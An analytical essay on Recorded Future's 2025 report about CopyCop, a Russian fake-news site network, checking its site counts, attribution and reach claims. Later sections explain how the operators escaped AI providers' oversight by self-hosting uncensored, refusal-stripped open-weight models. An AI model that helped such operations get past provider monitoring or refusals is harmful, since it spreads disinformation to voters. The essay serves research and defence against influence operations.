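# Recorded Future's September 2025 report on CopyCop, a Russian fake-news network that uses language models

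## The network before the report, 2023 to mid-2025

*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* is a threat-intelligence report on CopyCop, a covert Russian network of websites that pose as local newspapers, broadcasters and fact-checkers. The Insikt Group, the research division of the Boston security company Recorded Future, published it on 17 September 2025. Trade outlets such as SC Media repeated its headline figure of at least 200 new sites in under a year. The report offered evidence that the network wrote its articles with AI models on its own servers, where no AI company could cut off its access.

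By then the network had been running for about two years, and researchers, reporters and two governments had already described much of it.

### Dougan and his backers

John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine and Palm Beach County sheriff's deputy, is the person most closely tied to the sites. The fullest account of him is a Washington Post investigation of October 2024, which the Sun Journal republished. After a police department in Maine dismissed him in 2009, Dougan went back to Florida and built a website that smeared his former superiors. In 2016 he used it to post confidential data about thousands of police officers, federal agents and judges. The FBI searched his home, and he fled to Moscow. Russia gave him asylum in 2017 and citizenship in 2023.

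Dougan has made statements about the sites that are hard to reconcile. In March 2024 the New York Times wrote about a group of fake American newspapers and their links to Russia. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) reports that Dougan published a rebuttal, saying that he owned the new sites but that they were not part of a Russian operation. Seven months later he told the Post that he was not behind sites such as DCWeekly, the best known of them, and that "no one sends me money for anything".

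The Post's case against Dougan rests on more than 150 documents that a European intelligence service had obtained. They point to two sponsors. One is the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow think tank that the far-right ideologue Alexander Dugin founded and Valery Korovin runs. In 2019 Korovin had written to the Russian defense ministry proposing "an internet war against the U.S. on its territory". The other is the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. According to the Post, a GRU officer named Yury Khoroshenky served as the CGE's deputy director under a cover name and paid money directly into Dougan's Moscow bank account from April 2022. Dougan said someone must have fabricated the documents, and Korovin called most of the claims absurd. The European service handed over the documents to show the extent of Russian interference, so it presumably chose them for that purpose,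 and outsiders cannot check what it left out.

### How the sites work

The operators have followed much the same routine since 2023. They first register web addresses in batches, often leaving them idle. Before Germany's federal election of February 2025, they registered 94 addresses between 21 November and 5 January. Most of the sites were largely inactive until 7 January, when 443 posts appeared across 74 of them, according to Recorded Future's *Stimmen aus Moskau* (2025).

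The operators then fill the sites with articles from real outlets, rewritten with a political slant by a large language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write, rewrite and translate). They repeatedly published some of their instructions to the model by mistake. More than 90 articles on one British-themed site contained a request to rewrite French news "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". By March 2024 the sites had published over 19,000 articles, not counting DCWeekly's, and each site seemed to upload automatically once an hour.

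All this makes a site look like a working newspaper. The operators then publish a fabricated story about a particular person or government on one of the sites, often with a forged document or a video of a supposed whistleblower. In October 2023, DCWeekly reported that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million at a Cartier shop in New York. The supposed former Cartier employee in the accompanying video was a student and beauty salon manager from St. Petersburg. Another story was that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought two luxury yachts with American aid, and several senior Republicans cited it as a reason to stop funding Ukraine.

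Finally, pro-Russian influencers with large followings share the story. The operators also pay other influencers to share it, and they probably buy space in African and Middle Eastern news outlets, which makes one invented story look like several independent reports.

Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that the network's AI-written articles hardly circulated on social media, except for those from one French-language site. The planted stories, which people had probably written by hand, spread much more widely.

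### What AI changed at DCWeekly

DCWeekly switched to AI partway through its life, so its articles can be used to study how much the models helped with the filler. Researchers copied the site's archive before the BBC exposed it in December 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025) compares the 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and swapped in its own name. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched a source, now usually Fox News or Russian state media. One article from 20 September carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

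Daily output after the switch rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Production had slumped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers compared against the busier months before that to avoid inflating the figure. The operators also used AI to pick stories. Some articles accidentally included a score and its justification, such as a 75 for a Fox News piece about alleged abuses at the US tax service.

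The paper's evidence that coverage became broader is weaker. The researchers fitted a statistical model with 28 topics, estimated the share *p* of each topic in each article, and computed the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*. Entropy is zero when an article covers a single topic and grows as the article spreads over more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which the researchers call almost double, though it is about 1.6 times. Entropy also measures the mix of topics within each article, which is only an indirect guide to the whole site's range. The evidence for a shift in subject matter is clearer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. Much of the increase remained after the researchers controlled for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. They could not tell whether the operators intended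 this change or it was a side effect.

Wack and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults, using randomly chosen articles on the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Articles from both periods made people markedly more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods (a difference of 0.012 on a 0-to-1 scale, *p* = 0.513).

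The site more than doubled its output with no measurable loss of effect. I would not conclude much more than that from the result.

Twenty articles from one site is a small sample, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. According to the paper, other things inside the operation may also have changed in September 2023. Because the articles were drawn at random, most will have been filler, so the experiment reveals little about planted stories. The study covers only the tools of 2023, which the network rented from a commercial provider. It does not cover later models, which write much better, or the network's later move to running its own.

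### From twelve sites to a private server

Recorded Future's Insikt Group named the network CopyCop in May 2024, when it counted twelve sites. All of them used the same traffic counter, and when the analysts tried site numbers on it, one to twelve were valid. Some sites also shared security certificates, and part of the network ran on a server in Russia. Leftover text suggested that the network used OpenAI's models. At the time, Recorded Future reported only a "realistic possibility" that Russian government bodies supported or oversaw the network.

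That report came out on 9 May. Between 10 and 12 May the operators registered nearly all of 120 new web addresses, many with names suited to the coming US election, such as redstatereport and conservativecompass. Exposure had made them more careful. They stopped using the shared traffic counter, moved to American hosting companies and left fewer traces of AI on the new sites. Recorded Future counted 1,041 invented journalists on these sites, exactly ten per site in most cases.

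Their dependence on Western AI companies was harder to fix. A commercial model runs on its maker's computers, so the maker can see what a customer asks for and can close the account. There is a way around this:

- An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, anyone can download, run and alter.
- A self-hosted model runs on the user's own server, so no AI company sees the requests or can cut off access.
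- An uncensored model is an altered copy of an open-weight model that no longer declines requests the original was trained to decline.

In spring 2024, after Dougan's sites began to have trouble reaching Western AI systems, he pressed Korovin for money for a server that could run such models, according to the documents in the Post's account. Some of the GRU payments followed, and the new server started up that summer. NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, put the network's total views at 37.7 million in May and 64 million by October. A cumulative total would almost certainly have grown in the months before a presidential election even without the server, so the growth is weak evidence that the server brought in more views.

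The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced sanctions on the CGE and Korovin on 31 December 2024, in *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*. According to the Treasury, the GRU gave the CGE and "a network of U.S.-based facilitators" money for an AI server, the upkeep of at least 100 websites and part of the rent on the apartment that housed the server. The Post's account does not mention the rent or the facilitators, which suggests that the Treasury had its own information. But the two descriptions of the GRU unit match almost word for word, so the accounts may not be fully independent. The announcement does not mention Dougan, CopyCop or Storm-1516. Recorded Future later cited both the Post and the Treasury for the links between Dougan, the CGE and the GRU, but only the Post had named Dougan.

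By February 2025, when Insikt described the 94 German-language sites, it judged that CGE and the GRU were likely supporting CopyCop. It also judged that the Russian operations aimed at the German election, including CopyCop's, had very likely not meaningfully changed voters' behavior.

### CopyCop and Storm-1516

In May 2025 VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, published a study of 77 operations it attributed to Storm-1516. The full French text, from VIGINUM's parent body, the SGDSN, lists 35 operations against Ukraine's image and 42 against Western politicians and governments or the Russian opposition. At least 20 of the 77 concerned elections. VIGINUM confirmed Dougan's involvement but called Khoroshenky only a "potential" GRU officer. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), published the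 same day, went further and described Storm-1516 as a creation of the Russian state.

Storm-1516 was Microsoft's name for the operation that stages and spreads fabricated stories, until the company renamed it Neva Flood in March 2025. In June 2024 Recorded Future still treated Storm-1516 as separate from CopyCop, and remarked that a video on one CopyCop site resembled the tactics Microsoft had described. By February 2025 Recorded Future was writing "CopyCop (aka Storm-1516)", and it did so again in the September report.

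VIGINUM defines Storm-1516 as a way of operating, meaning a set of techniques and resources, and CopyCop as a network of sites whose operators take part directly in Storm-1516. A planted story can first appear on a CopyCop site, on a throwaway social media account or through a paid third party. Both were involved, for example, when CopyCop's operators registered a copy of the website of President Macron's coalition in June 2024. The fake site offered voters a 100-euro "Macron bonus" for their vote and asked for their social security numbers.

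Researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina, who first identified the network, define it more broadly. The PNAS Nexus paper, which has three Clemson researchers among its four authors, uses neither name in its text. It describes DCWeekly as one outlet of a Russian operation that also placed stories through media in West Africa, Turkey, India and Egypt. Recorded Future cites other Clemson work on the close ties between CopyCop, Storm-1516 and the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian front organization once financed by the late mercenary chief Yevgeny Prigozhin.

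The choice of name affects what is being counted. VIGINUM counted 77 planted stories, while Recorded Future counts websites, most of which have never carried one. VIGINUM's usage fits the method better, since a Storm-1516 story can spread without appearing on a CopyCop site, and those sites can publish rewritten news for months without a planted story.

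## The new websites and their targets, 2025

### Counting the sites

The figure of at least 200 new sites is the sum of the counts in the body of the September report: 35 sites aimed at Americans, 141 invented French news outlets, one imitation of the public broadcaster France Télévisions, nine editions of a fake fact-checking service called Truefact, two Canadian sites and twelve others. The 94 German sites from February bring the total to 294, but Recorded Future wrote "over 300" in the summary and "at least 300" in the body. Most of the counts are minimums, so the network may well have had more than 300 sites, but the analysts did not identify that many in the two reports.

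The appendices list the addresses, so anyone can check the count:

| Group | Sites stated in the text | Addresses in the appendices | Separately registered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Truefact | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| French | 142 | 139 | 102 |
| Canadian | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Total | 200 | 198 | 149 |

Most of the gap between 198 and 149 comes from mirrors, which are copies of a website served at a second address. The owner of second.fr can create any address ending in .second.fr without registering another name. From March 2025, CopyCop's operators created addresses of the form first.fr.second.fr, which show the same pages as first.fr. If the registrar cancels first.fr, the copy stays up because it depends only on second.fr. The French list contains 37 such mirrors, which depend on 20 other sites in the network. They are not new outlets, but they make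 the network harder to remove and give each article one more address.

All ten Truefact addresses share one domain name, which the operators registered in March 2025 and began using on 1 July. The two French editions started as copies of sites from the 2024 French election. Recorded Future based its finding that the network had begun publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili on three of the editions. The Swahili edition had its own title, Habari Afrika. The Turkish and Ukrainian editions still carried their web template's sample masthead, "The World Times", and the Ukrainian edition also ran articles in French.

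Recorded Future attributed seven of the twelve "other" addresses, one of them a duplicate, to Dougan's own software projects, including a video platform. Without those projects, 145 separately registered names remain, or 153 sites if each Truefact edition counts as a separate site. That is still more than the 120 or so addresses of May 2024, so the network did grow, but by about a quarter less than the headline suggests.

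The report's dates are also imprecise. In the summary, Recorded Future describes growth "since March 2025", and SC Media repeated that month. But the body of the report gives January as the start, and the operators registered all 35 American sites on 29 January. One French site, which poses as a royalist party, dates from August 2024; the analysts found it only because it shared servers with the newer ones. According to Recorded Future's February report, the operators registered fifteen of the German sites on 14 December 2024 alone.

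### France and the United States

Of the 145 names, 137 (about 94 percent) belonged to sites made for French or American audiences. News reports of the findings tended to list the countries involved, which made the network look more evenly spread than it was.

The French sites mostly posed as regional papers or patriotic news outlets. In April 2025 one of them, Le Quotidien Français, published a forged WhatsApp chat in which officials discussed arrest warrants for Marine Le Pen and three other right-wing politicians. In July the operators registered the site imitating France Télévisions, and two days later it carried a story that the government had sold its controlling stake in EDF, the national energy company, to a deputy prime minister of Ukraine. Another site, Courrier France 24, put its own logo on videos edited to look like television news, a new format for the network.

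Some of these sites also used the stolen names of real reporters. Gnida Project, a group of researchers that tracks Storm-1516, found contributors to the magazines Public and Voici listed as authors on Courrier France 24. Its *Disinformation update* (2025) showed that several of the author pages still had other people's names in their web addresses, those of writers for Stratpol, a pro-Kremlin analysis site in French. The operators had apparently set up the pages with the Stratpol writers' names and then replaced those names with the reporters'.

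The American sites posed as local papers and broadcasters but mostly ran national and foreign news, with a strong emphasis on Ukraine. Two of their stories linked Ukraine to things that already angered many American conservatives. In March 2025, an older CopyCop site claimed that Zelensky was paying journalists to attack Donald Trump and published a forged letter from Zelensky's office as proof. Two of the new American sites then carried the story. In April, another of the new sites posted a video in which a supposed member of a Mexican cartel said that Ukraine was selling American weapons to the cartels.

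### Canada, Armenia and Moldova

Only one of the two Canadian sites was clearly aimed at Canadians. The other, Toronto Journal, published a false story that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had killed polar bears on a hunting trip. Recorded Future dates the story to July 2024, which must be an error, since Gnida Project dates it to about 4 July 2025 and describes the site as newly created.

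The site aimed at Canadians, Alberta Separatist, posed as a grassroots movement for the province's independence. The operators registered it on 2 May 2025, amid real calls for a referendum. It accused Ottawa of the "systematic theft" of Alberta's wealth to benefit poorer provinces such as Quebec. Unlike most CopyCop sites, it had its own social media accounts, including on TikTok and YouTube. Recorded Future gives no follower or view counts for these accounts. It judges only that CopyCop "likely" runs the site.

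In the Armenian case, the operators used one site to support another. On 25 June 2025 Courrier France 24 published an article under a stolen byline about Orano, the French state-owned nuclear fuel company. The article claimed that Orano was sending nuclear waste to Armenia and donating to a fund linked to the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, according to The Insider's *Russian propaganda group Storm-1516 is using identities of real journalists* (2025). Two days later a site called Green Armenia accused Orano of plotting with the US government to bury waste in Dilijan National Park. It cited "French media reports" and linked to the Courrier France 24 article. Accounts that had often shared CopyCop stories then posted both articles. Orano rejected the claim. Recorded Future describes Green Armenia as an imitation of Armenia's Green Party, while Gnida Project calls it a fake environmental group.

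Green Armenia is the only Armenian site in the appendices, but the number of sites is a poor guide to how heavily the operators targeted a country. Gnida Project counted six planted stories against Armenian politicians between late April and late June. One, on a French CopyCop site, claimed that Pashinyan had bought a villa in France with French aid money. Others spread as videos without appearing on a website. Pashinyan was moving closer to France and seeking better relations with Turkey and Azerbaijan, and Armenia was due to hold parliamentary elections in 2026.

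Moldova's elections were nearer, in September 2025. A site called The EU Insider published an article dated 22 May and falsely attributed it to Radu Dumitrescu, a journalist at the English-language outlet Romania Insider. The article used a fake quotation to claim that the mayor of the capital, Chișinău, had accused President Maia Sandu of embezzling American aid meant for energy infrastructure.

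Much of the other material against Sandu came from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which publishes long "investigations" in the style of a human rights group. In July 2025 it published what it called a secret decree allowing Moldovan police to kill citizens without punishment. Recorded Future's *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections* (2025) found no such decree on the president's website and noted that the document's header was off-center and one of its articles was misaligned.

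Social media platforms probably limit the visibility of links to the foundation's own site. A Brazilian contributor, Lucas Leiroz, therefore republishes its stories on Veterans Today, an American conspiracy site, and influencers share those links instead. In mid-July, when the foundation accused Sandu's party of preparing to rig the vote, Leiroz also linked to a French version of the story on Truefact. Two influencers posted another copy of one of the foundation's articles within 20 minutes of each other, in identical words.

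This overlap does not prove that one team runs all the campaigns. A Gnida Project researcher told The Insider that there was no direct evidence of a single group coordinating them, and that the fact that the foundation had published a fake story about Sandu did not prove the story was Storm-1516's work.

The appendices also understate the effort against Moldova. *Still marching on(line)*, by Nazari, Buziashvili and colleagues, identified eleven more sites that are not on Recorded Future's lists, all registered between 15 July and 16 August 2025 and eight of them in Romanian. One, EU Files, published about 200 articles in six days. The only original one was a planted story that Sandu's party had sold off the country's electricity. The researchers attributed the sites to Storm-1516 by behavior, such as stolen bylines and the same group of accounts sharing the stories, which is weaker evidence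 of a common operator than shared servers would be.

### How Recorded Future attributed the sites

Evidence from web servers links the American sites to Dougan. Most of the sites used Cloudflare, a service that hides which server a website runs on. The analysts judged that the sites almost certainly all ran on one rented server, where they also found Truefact's African edition. Truefact's German edition ran on a different server, in Russia, along with an older CopyCop site and several of Dougan's personal projects. Both editions' addresses are extensions of the same registered name, and only whoever controls that name can decide which servers they use. So whoever ran Truefact had access to both servers.

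The published evidence is thinner for the French sites. Recorded Future lists the site names, seven server addresses and the throwaway email accounts that the operators used to register the sites, but it does not show which servers and accounts belong to which sites, so outsiders cannot retrace the attribution of a particular site from the appendix alone. Only the owner of second.fr can create first.fr.second.fr, so each mirror is a sign that one operator runs both sites. The 37 mirrors connect 57 of the 102 French names, but only in groups of two to four.

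Other clues are weak on their own. Anyone can use the template behind several Truefact editions, and unrelated customers often share a commercial server. The registration of 35 similar names on a single day is less likely to be a coincidence. Shares by known influencers are the least specific clue, because the same people also promote the foundation's stories.

Recorded Future expresses its conclusions in the vocabulary that US intelligence agencies use. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees those agencies, is better known as ICD 203. It gives each phrase a range of probability:

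- "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent.
- "Very likely" means 80 to 95 percent.
- "Almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent.

The analysts judge it "very likely" that Dougan operates the sites with support from the CGE and the GRU, which allows a 5 to 20 percent chance that some part of that statement is wrong. They rate the links to the Alberta and royalist sites only "likely", which allows up to a 45 percent chance of error, but they include both sites in the total of 200.

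Analysts choose these percentages by judgment rather than calculating them from data. ODNI also requires agencies to explain how confident they are in the basis for a judgment, which is separate from how probable the judgment is. An analyst might think something very likely based on one weak source. Recorded Future says it also uses confidence levels, but it gives none for the attribution to Dougan.

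### How far the stories spread

By September 2025, only six of the 35 American sites had carried a planted story or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news. The operators keep sites in reserve until they need one, so these were not necessarily failures, but the additional sites had not yet brought more readers. Recorded Future gives no similar count for the French sites. It says four of the new ones carried planted stories, and Gnida Project adds a fifth, Enquête du Jour, which ran a false story about a surgeon's death and Brigitte Macron. None of the five had a mirror on the list, so the mirrors that were in use seem to have been protecting filler articles.

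Recorded Future nevertheless calls CopyCop's impact "significant" by comparison with other Russian networks. It relies on a scale by Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, which the Brookings Institution in Washington published in 2020. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, sorts operations into six categories:

1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms.
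3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. It leaves social media, and mainstream news outlets repeat it.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

According to Recorded Future, CopyCop's stories routinely reach categories three and four and have reached category five before. The story about Zelensky's yachts, which senior Republicans repeated, fits category five. Recorded Future does not rate the new cases individually in its September report. It says the stories regularly get "high rates of organic engagement" but gives no view or share counts. Some of that engagement may not be organic, because the network pays influencers to post.

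Category four is easier to reach than it seems because Recorded Future counted hostile coverage too in its Moldova report, so a fact-check that debunks a story can raise its rating. By that rule, the Orano story reached category four when the French broadcaster TF1 debunked it. Fact-checks may bring a false story to new people, but those people see the correction along with it.

None of the categories measures whether anyone believed a story. Brookings presents this as an advantage, since analysts can use the scale "without having to measure changes in behavior of those targeted". That is reasonable for ranking operations quickly, but it is not enough to establish influence. According to SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), that requires comparing what people did with what they would probably have done without the operation. Recorded Future made no such comparison for CopyCop.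 Two weeks before its CopyCop report, it had found limited evidence that Russian operations, including the foundation's, had meaningfully influenced Moldovan voters.

In the Moldovan case, Nazari and colleagues counted roughly 45 million views for the posts they examined on X. A staged video of ballots already marked for Sandu's party drew several million views but only about 10,000 likes and a few hundred reposts. A single post by an Ivanka Trump fan account drew 2.4 million of those views. Most viewers may have scrolled past, or someone may have inflated the view counts.

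The Breakout Scale is an even poorer fit for the filler sites. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) describes it as suited to operations that depend on going viral and points to its limits with others. Recorded Future warned that CopyCop's articles might also reach people through chatbots that are trained on them or find them in web searches. The scale would not register an article that reached people this way without being shared.

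## The evidence that the network ran its own language models

Of all the changes in CopyCop's methods, Recorded Future gave most prominence to one: the operators now ran their own language models instead of renting access from a Western AI company. The finding combines several claims, and the analysts' confidence varies between claims and sometimes between passages:

| Claim | Recorded Future's wording |
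|---|---|
| A language model rewrites the articles | "almost certainly" |
| The operators run uncensored models themselves | "very likely" in one passage, "likely" in another, no hedge in the summary |
| The model derives from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model | "likely" |
| It is one of two particular altered copies | "likely" in the key findings, "potentially" in the body |

Later accounts left out the hedges. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states as fact that the network used Llama 3. Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* does the same for the network's use of self-hosted, uncensored models.

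### Leftover text in the articles

On 19 February 2025 bayoucity.news, an American-themed site not on the list of new ones, published an article containing a model's reply to its operator. According to the reply, the operator had asked the model to rewrite a text and return it as JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. The reply added that the model could not visit websites and would rely on what it knew up to its "knowledge cutoff of January 2023", the date its training data ended. The request for JSON suggests that software passes articles from the model to the site, which fits the hourly uploads of 2024.

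Similar text appeared in a planted story. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with drones in Operation Spiderweb. That month two of the new American sites, Silver City News and WVAL News, published an "exclusive" about a huge attack Russia was supposedly preparing in retaliation. The story cited alleged leaks of NATO intelligence and listed Kyiv, Lviv, Khmelnytskyi, Dnipro and Kharkiv among the targets. Recorded Future thought the operators likely wanted to make Russia look strong after Ukraine's success and to feed war fatigue in the West.

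The Silver City News version ended with the note "Please note that this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". Another leftover remark described the tone as objective and focused on "the information presented in the intelligence report". Someone had evidently given a model an existing text to rework and published the result without reading it to the end. A model produced at least the final version of this story, whereas people had probably written the planted stories in 2024 by hand.

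The Slovenian branch of InfoDefense, another pro-Russian influence network, then spread the story. It next appeared on Pravda Balkan, a site belonging to Portal Kombat, a Russian network that probably publishes far more than CopyCop does. Both networks already promote Russian material, so these steps aren't evidence that the story convinced an outside editor. A Balkan site is also not an obvious way to reach Americans, the intended audience of Silver City News. Recorded Future gives no audience figures.

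Text left over from a language model's output is strong evidence that a model wrote the articles, but it is little help in working out where the model ran, since CopyCop's sites published plenty of such text when the network still used OpenAI's models.

### Signs of a private server

The evidence for self-hosting comes mostly from Dougan. At a roundtable in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". He wanted models without Western bias, trained "from the Russian perspective". He said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for access to its articles so that he could retrain Western models on them. He also mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama.

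In June 2025, he told French media that he ran his own models instead of using commercial services. Frames from the interview show a script with a function named restart_ollama. Ollama is a program for running language models on one's own computer, and a function that restarts it would be useful for a system that runs unattended for long periods.

The analysts also found a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface for language models, at chat.darkpulsar.ai in March 2025. The domain is one of the Dougan projects they traced to a server in Russia. Two months earlier, it had briefly shown a different login page with the slogan "Shining information to websites worldwide, like a pulsar beacon". The slogan would suit a tool for sending articles to many sites, but it is weak evidence of what the software did.

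None of these clues is conclusive. Open WebUI can connect to commercial models as well as local ones, and a login page does not show which kind is in use. The script is evidence that Dougan used Ollama, but not that its output went to CopyCop's sites. Dougan has contradicted himself about the network before, and he had reason to want to look technically capable to a Russian audience. The interview was unavailable by the time Recorded Future published, so readers must rely on the company's screenshot and description.

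Still, a web scan, a public event and a television interview all suggest that the network ran its own language models. They also agree with the Washington Post's account, published in the Sun Journal, of the GRU-backed server. Dougan had dismissed the documents behind that account as fabricated, but his private messages, which hackers obtained, suggest otherwise. According to *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), he sent the Post's article to all his friends and became convinced that one of them, a former British soldier named Mike Jones, had leaked the information. Dougan would have had little reason to look for a leaker if he believed the documents were fabricated.

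"Very likely" therefore seems fair for self-hosting. The evidence that the models were uncensored is weaker, because it rests largely on Dougan's remark at the roundtable. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) gives one reason an operator might want such a model. Unaltered models complied with an average of 19.2 percent of its test requests, which included requests for election disinformation and criminal instructions, and altered models complied far more often. But most of CopyCop's output is rewritten news, which OpenAI's models had already produced for the network. Losing access to a commercial service was probably a bigger problem for the operators than refusals were.

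### From Llama to two named models

Recorded Future used the January 2023 cutoff to narrow the search. It wrote that the closest candidate was an uncensored model based on "Llama-3.1-8b" (8b means eight billion parameters), which it said had a cutoff of March 2023. That cutoff belongs to a different version, Llama 3 8B, according to Meta's model card. Meta gives December 2023 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The analysts name two copies, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored. Both are labeled Llama 3, the older version, and Ollama's *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3* confirms that Dolphin is based on it. The "3.1" is most likely a slip, since the analysts write "Llama-3-8b" in their key findings. With that correction, the argument is at least consistent, and the gap between the cutoff in the article and the official one is two months. If they did mean Llama 3.1, the gap is eleven months and both named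 copies belong to the wrong version.

A bigger problem is that a model's statement about its own cutoff is poor evidence of which model it is. The analysts concede that such dates can be inexact, and cite *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024). *Dated Data* tests whether the cutoff a maker announces matches what the model absorbed, without asking any model for its cutoff. The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. The RedPajama model's training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model predicted versions from mid-2019 best because its web data contained many older copies.

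Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked 35 models for their training cutoffs. They compared the answers with the dates given by the models' makers and with the point at which each model's performance on 1,713 questions about news events dropped. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, but OpenAI gives July 2024 and the test pointed to September 2023. Llama 3.1 8B gave December 2023, in line with Meta's model card. Only Command R+, a downloadable model from the Canadian company Cohere, gave January 2023, the date in the CopyCop article. The study did not test Llama 3 8B or either altered copy, so its results do not rule those out, but they do show that the date fits at least one model outside the Llama family.

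Language models are also unreliable about individual facts. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested Llama 3.3 70B on American economic data from specific dates. Its accuracy fell to chance for facts after mid-2021, but its output still indicated that it had the answers for facts up to early 2023.

This matters for identifying the model's size as well as its version, because the cutoff is the main reason to think the network used the 8B model rather than the 70B one. Dolphin 2.9 comes in both sizes, and a server paid for by a military intelligence service could plausibly have run the larger one.

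The analysts chose the two copies by popularity, picking the most popular uncensored versions on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and in Ollama's own library. Ollama lists about 942,600 downloads of Dolphin, counting both sizes. That makes Dolphin a sensible first guess, but there are many alternatives. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* covers 8,608 repositories of altered open-weight models. And if TASS did give Dougan its articles and he retrained a model on them, the result would not exactly match any public copy.

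The analysts rate both the 8B Llama base and the two named copies as "likely" (55 to 80 percent). For both ratings to hold, the identification of the two copies must have at least a 69 percent chance of being right if the base is right (0.55 ÷ 0.80), which is higher than download counts can support.

The evidence for self-hosting is good. The operators plausibly used a Llama model, but the evidence for that depends heavily on Dougan's word, and the exact model is a guess. They may also have used a non-Llama model for the French sites, which were most of the new ones. Meta intended Llama 3 for use in English, and all the leftover text that Recorded Future quotes is in English.

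The hack of Dougan's devices has so far not shown whether the operators have moved to a newer or a Chinese AI model. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"*, confirms that the CGE financed Dougan's work but does not name a model.

### The price of independence

Running its own models freed the network from AI companies' oversight but probably lowered the quality of its output. Recorded Future notes that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. One CopyCop site published a model's reply that described the input text as "not entirely clear" and included a question about what the JSON should contain.

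Small models are also weaker to begin with. In tests by Meta, the chat version of Llama 3 8B scored 68.4 on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, while the 70B version scored 82.0. On a programming test, the scores were 62.2 and 81.7. Neither test measures how well a model rewrites news, so the scores are only a rough guide.

Recorded Future does not separate the effects of the models' size and alteration from the operators' carelessness. A check for valid JSON would probably have stopped some of these replies before publication, and the operators had made similar mistakes with OpenAI's models. The report gives no error rate for either period, so readers can't tell how much worse the private models were.

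### What AI companies can monitor

The last of the September report's six recommendations is that AI providers "track the use of their products by foreign malign influence operations". A company can do that for customers who use a model on its servers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), for example, describes misuse the company investigated. Meta cannot track the use of its models in the same way when they run on a server in Moscow.

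The same limit applies to cybercrime tools. In The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*, a security researcher compares tools built on xAI's Grok with others built on Mixtral, an open-weight model. He says xAI could in theory recognize the tools' instructions and revoke their access to Grok, though he expects the toolmakers to keep trying to evade detection. Criminals can host Mixtral themselves.

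Meta's main remaining tool is its licence, which is unlikely to deter an operator in Russia who works with military intelligence. The Llama 3 terms forbid "the creation or promotion of disinformation" and provide an email address for reporting violations. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, who must then delete the model. Ollama distributes Dolphin with this licence attached.

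Other companies, such as web hosts and registrars, are better placed to disrupt a network that writes its articles on its own machine. According to Recorded Future, the server behind the American sites belonged to Akamai, an American company. The operators also depend on Cloudflare and on registrars. None of the report's six recommendations is addressed to web hosts or registrars.

### The case for and against open weights

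Critics of open-weight release can cite CopyCop as an example. Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, around the time that Dougan's sites began to lose access to Western AI systems and a few months before his new server started up. If the operators did use Llama 3, a free download let them continue after commercial AI services had become harder to use, and investigators lost a source of evidence because no provider had a record of the requests.

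Meta's general defence, published with Llama 3, is that openness makes AI products safer and more useful, speeds up innovation and enlarges the market. It acknowledged that some risks would remain and offered developers extra safety tools, but it let each developer decide which safeguards to use. That offers no protection when the developer is the one spreading disinformation. However, Meta's argument is about the benefits across all users, and one propaganda network is not enough evidence that the harms outweigh them.

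Withholding Llama 3 also might not have made much difference. Other companies had already released open-weight models that could rewrite a news story, and the network had started out using OpenAI's models even though they were closed. AI also had not made DCWeekly's articles measurably more persuasive.

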